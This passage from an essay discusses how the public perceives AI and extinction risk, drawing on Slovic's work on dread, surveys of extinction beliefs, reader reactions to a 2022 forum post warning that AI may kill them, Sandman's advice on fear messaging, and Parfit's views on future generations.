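However, people who call something risky may mean more than that it kills many people. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) reviews research in which members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed yearly deaths. Laypeople's rankings depended more on *dread*, which is highest for dangers that seem uncontrollable, unfair and capable of killing many people at once. They also depended on how unfamiliar a danger was, especially if it was new, hard to observe or poorly understood by scientists.

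Slovic doesn't dismiss these concerns as mistakes. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody, but it was enormously costly for the nuclear industry, partly because people took it as a sign that experts didn't have the technology under control. Rogue AI would score high on both dread and unfamiliarity, so people might want much stricter rules for it than for a familiar danger that was equally likely to kill them.

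But few people seem to make extinction their top priority. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with a total of 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing human extinction, but they saw it as one important issue among several. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said the chance would have to be around 30% for prevention to be the very highest priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change participants' views on how important prevention was.

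The 5% may not be a settled belief, given how much the answer format changed the public's estimates in the earlier survey. The gap between 5% and 30% is more informative, because it suggests many people could accept that extinction is fairly likely and still put other problems first.

### Telling people that AI may kill them

The 2022 forum post was meant to make the danger feel personal. Its author thought that calling AI safety a cause for people who care about the distant future made it sound abstract and drew newcomers into philosophical arguments they didn't need to have. The post worked for at least one reader, who had known about the risk for some time but hadn't felt until then that it could kill them, and not only "humanity".

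Others found the post upsetting. One reader worried that telling people they might die would make them less playful and imaginative, and lead them to choose worse projects and careers. He thought feeling the danger vividly might help someone who already knows what to do, such as a soldier, but could harm those still trying to understand the problem. He added that even a general would probably make more mistakes if he dwelt on his own death.

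Another reader worried about the mental health of young people in the effective altruism movement. For some of those the reader had met, suicide or risky behaviour seemed a greater danger over the next decade than an existential catastrophe. The reader also suspected that poor mental health was linked to a strong focus on dying in such a catastrophe, but called this only an intuition.

The post's author said this had been his biggest hesitation about publishing, and that he was open to the argument that the post had done more harm than good. He tried to reassure readers by saying that 3.7% was not very high. Another reader replied that even the 5% risk from ordinary causes was frightening.

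These reactions come from a few people who chose to comment, so they don't show which effect is more common. Sandman, who has advised organisations for decades on how to talk about risk, thinks fear can have either effect. Moderate fear can lead people to take precautions, but people who can't bear their fear may deny the danger. He says some women terrified of breast cancer don't check themselves for lumps, and that many people during the Cold War underestimated the chance of nuclear war because it was too awful to think about. Insisting that the danger is serious would only push such people further into denial.

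People may also do nothing because they believe that no action would help, or that their own actions wouldn't. Telling them that AI is their most likely cause of death would not change that belief, and might make them more fatalistic. Some will resist the claim because they dislike the proposed remedies. Sandman notes that people who look forward to the benefits of AI have a motive to play down its dangers, while people who already favour strict regulation readily believe in a danger that calls for it.

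He concludes that statistics do surprisingly little to change behaviour. He thinks Americans began wearing seat belts mainly to avoid fines and set an example for their children. If he is right, a warning about AI is more likely to be useful if it includes something specific the listener can do, such as supporting a particular law. But his advice comes mostly from professional experience with other dangers, and a warning about AI could work differently.

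### Future generations

Counting people who haven't been born wouldn't change the ranking, but it could change which dangers deserve the most effort. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction rules out every future generation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019), he expected most people to disagree.

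Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States. Most thought that humanity should prevent extinction, but they didn't consider it uniquely bad compared with a disaster from which people could recover. Shulman and Thornley report that the share who did consider it uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when participants were asked to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were also asked to suppose that life in the future would be much better than it is now.

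Someone who cares a lot about future generations would probably give nuclear war a lower priority relative to AI. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's future at only 0.1%, a hundredth of his figure for AI. However, a war could leave survivors more vulnerable to other disasters.

The same person might also want to build refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The refuges would hardly change the average person's chance of dying in a catastrophe, because almost everyone would be outside them.
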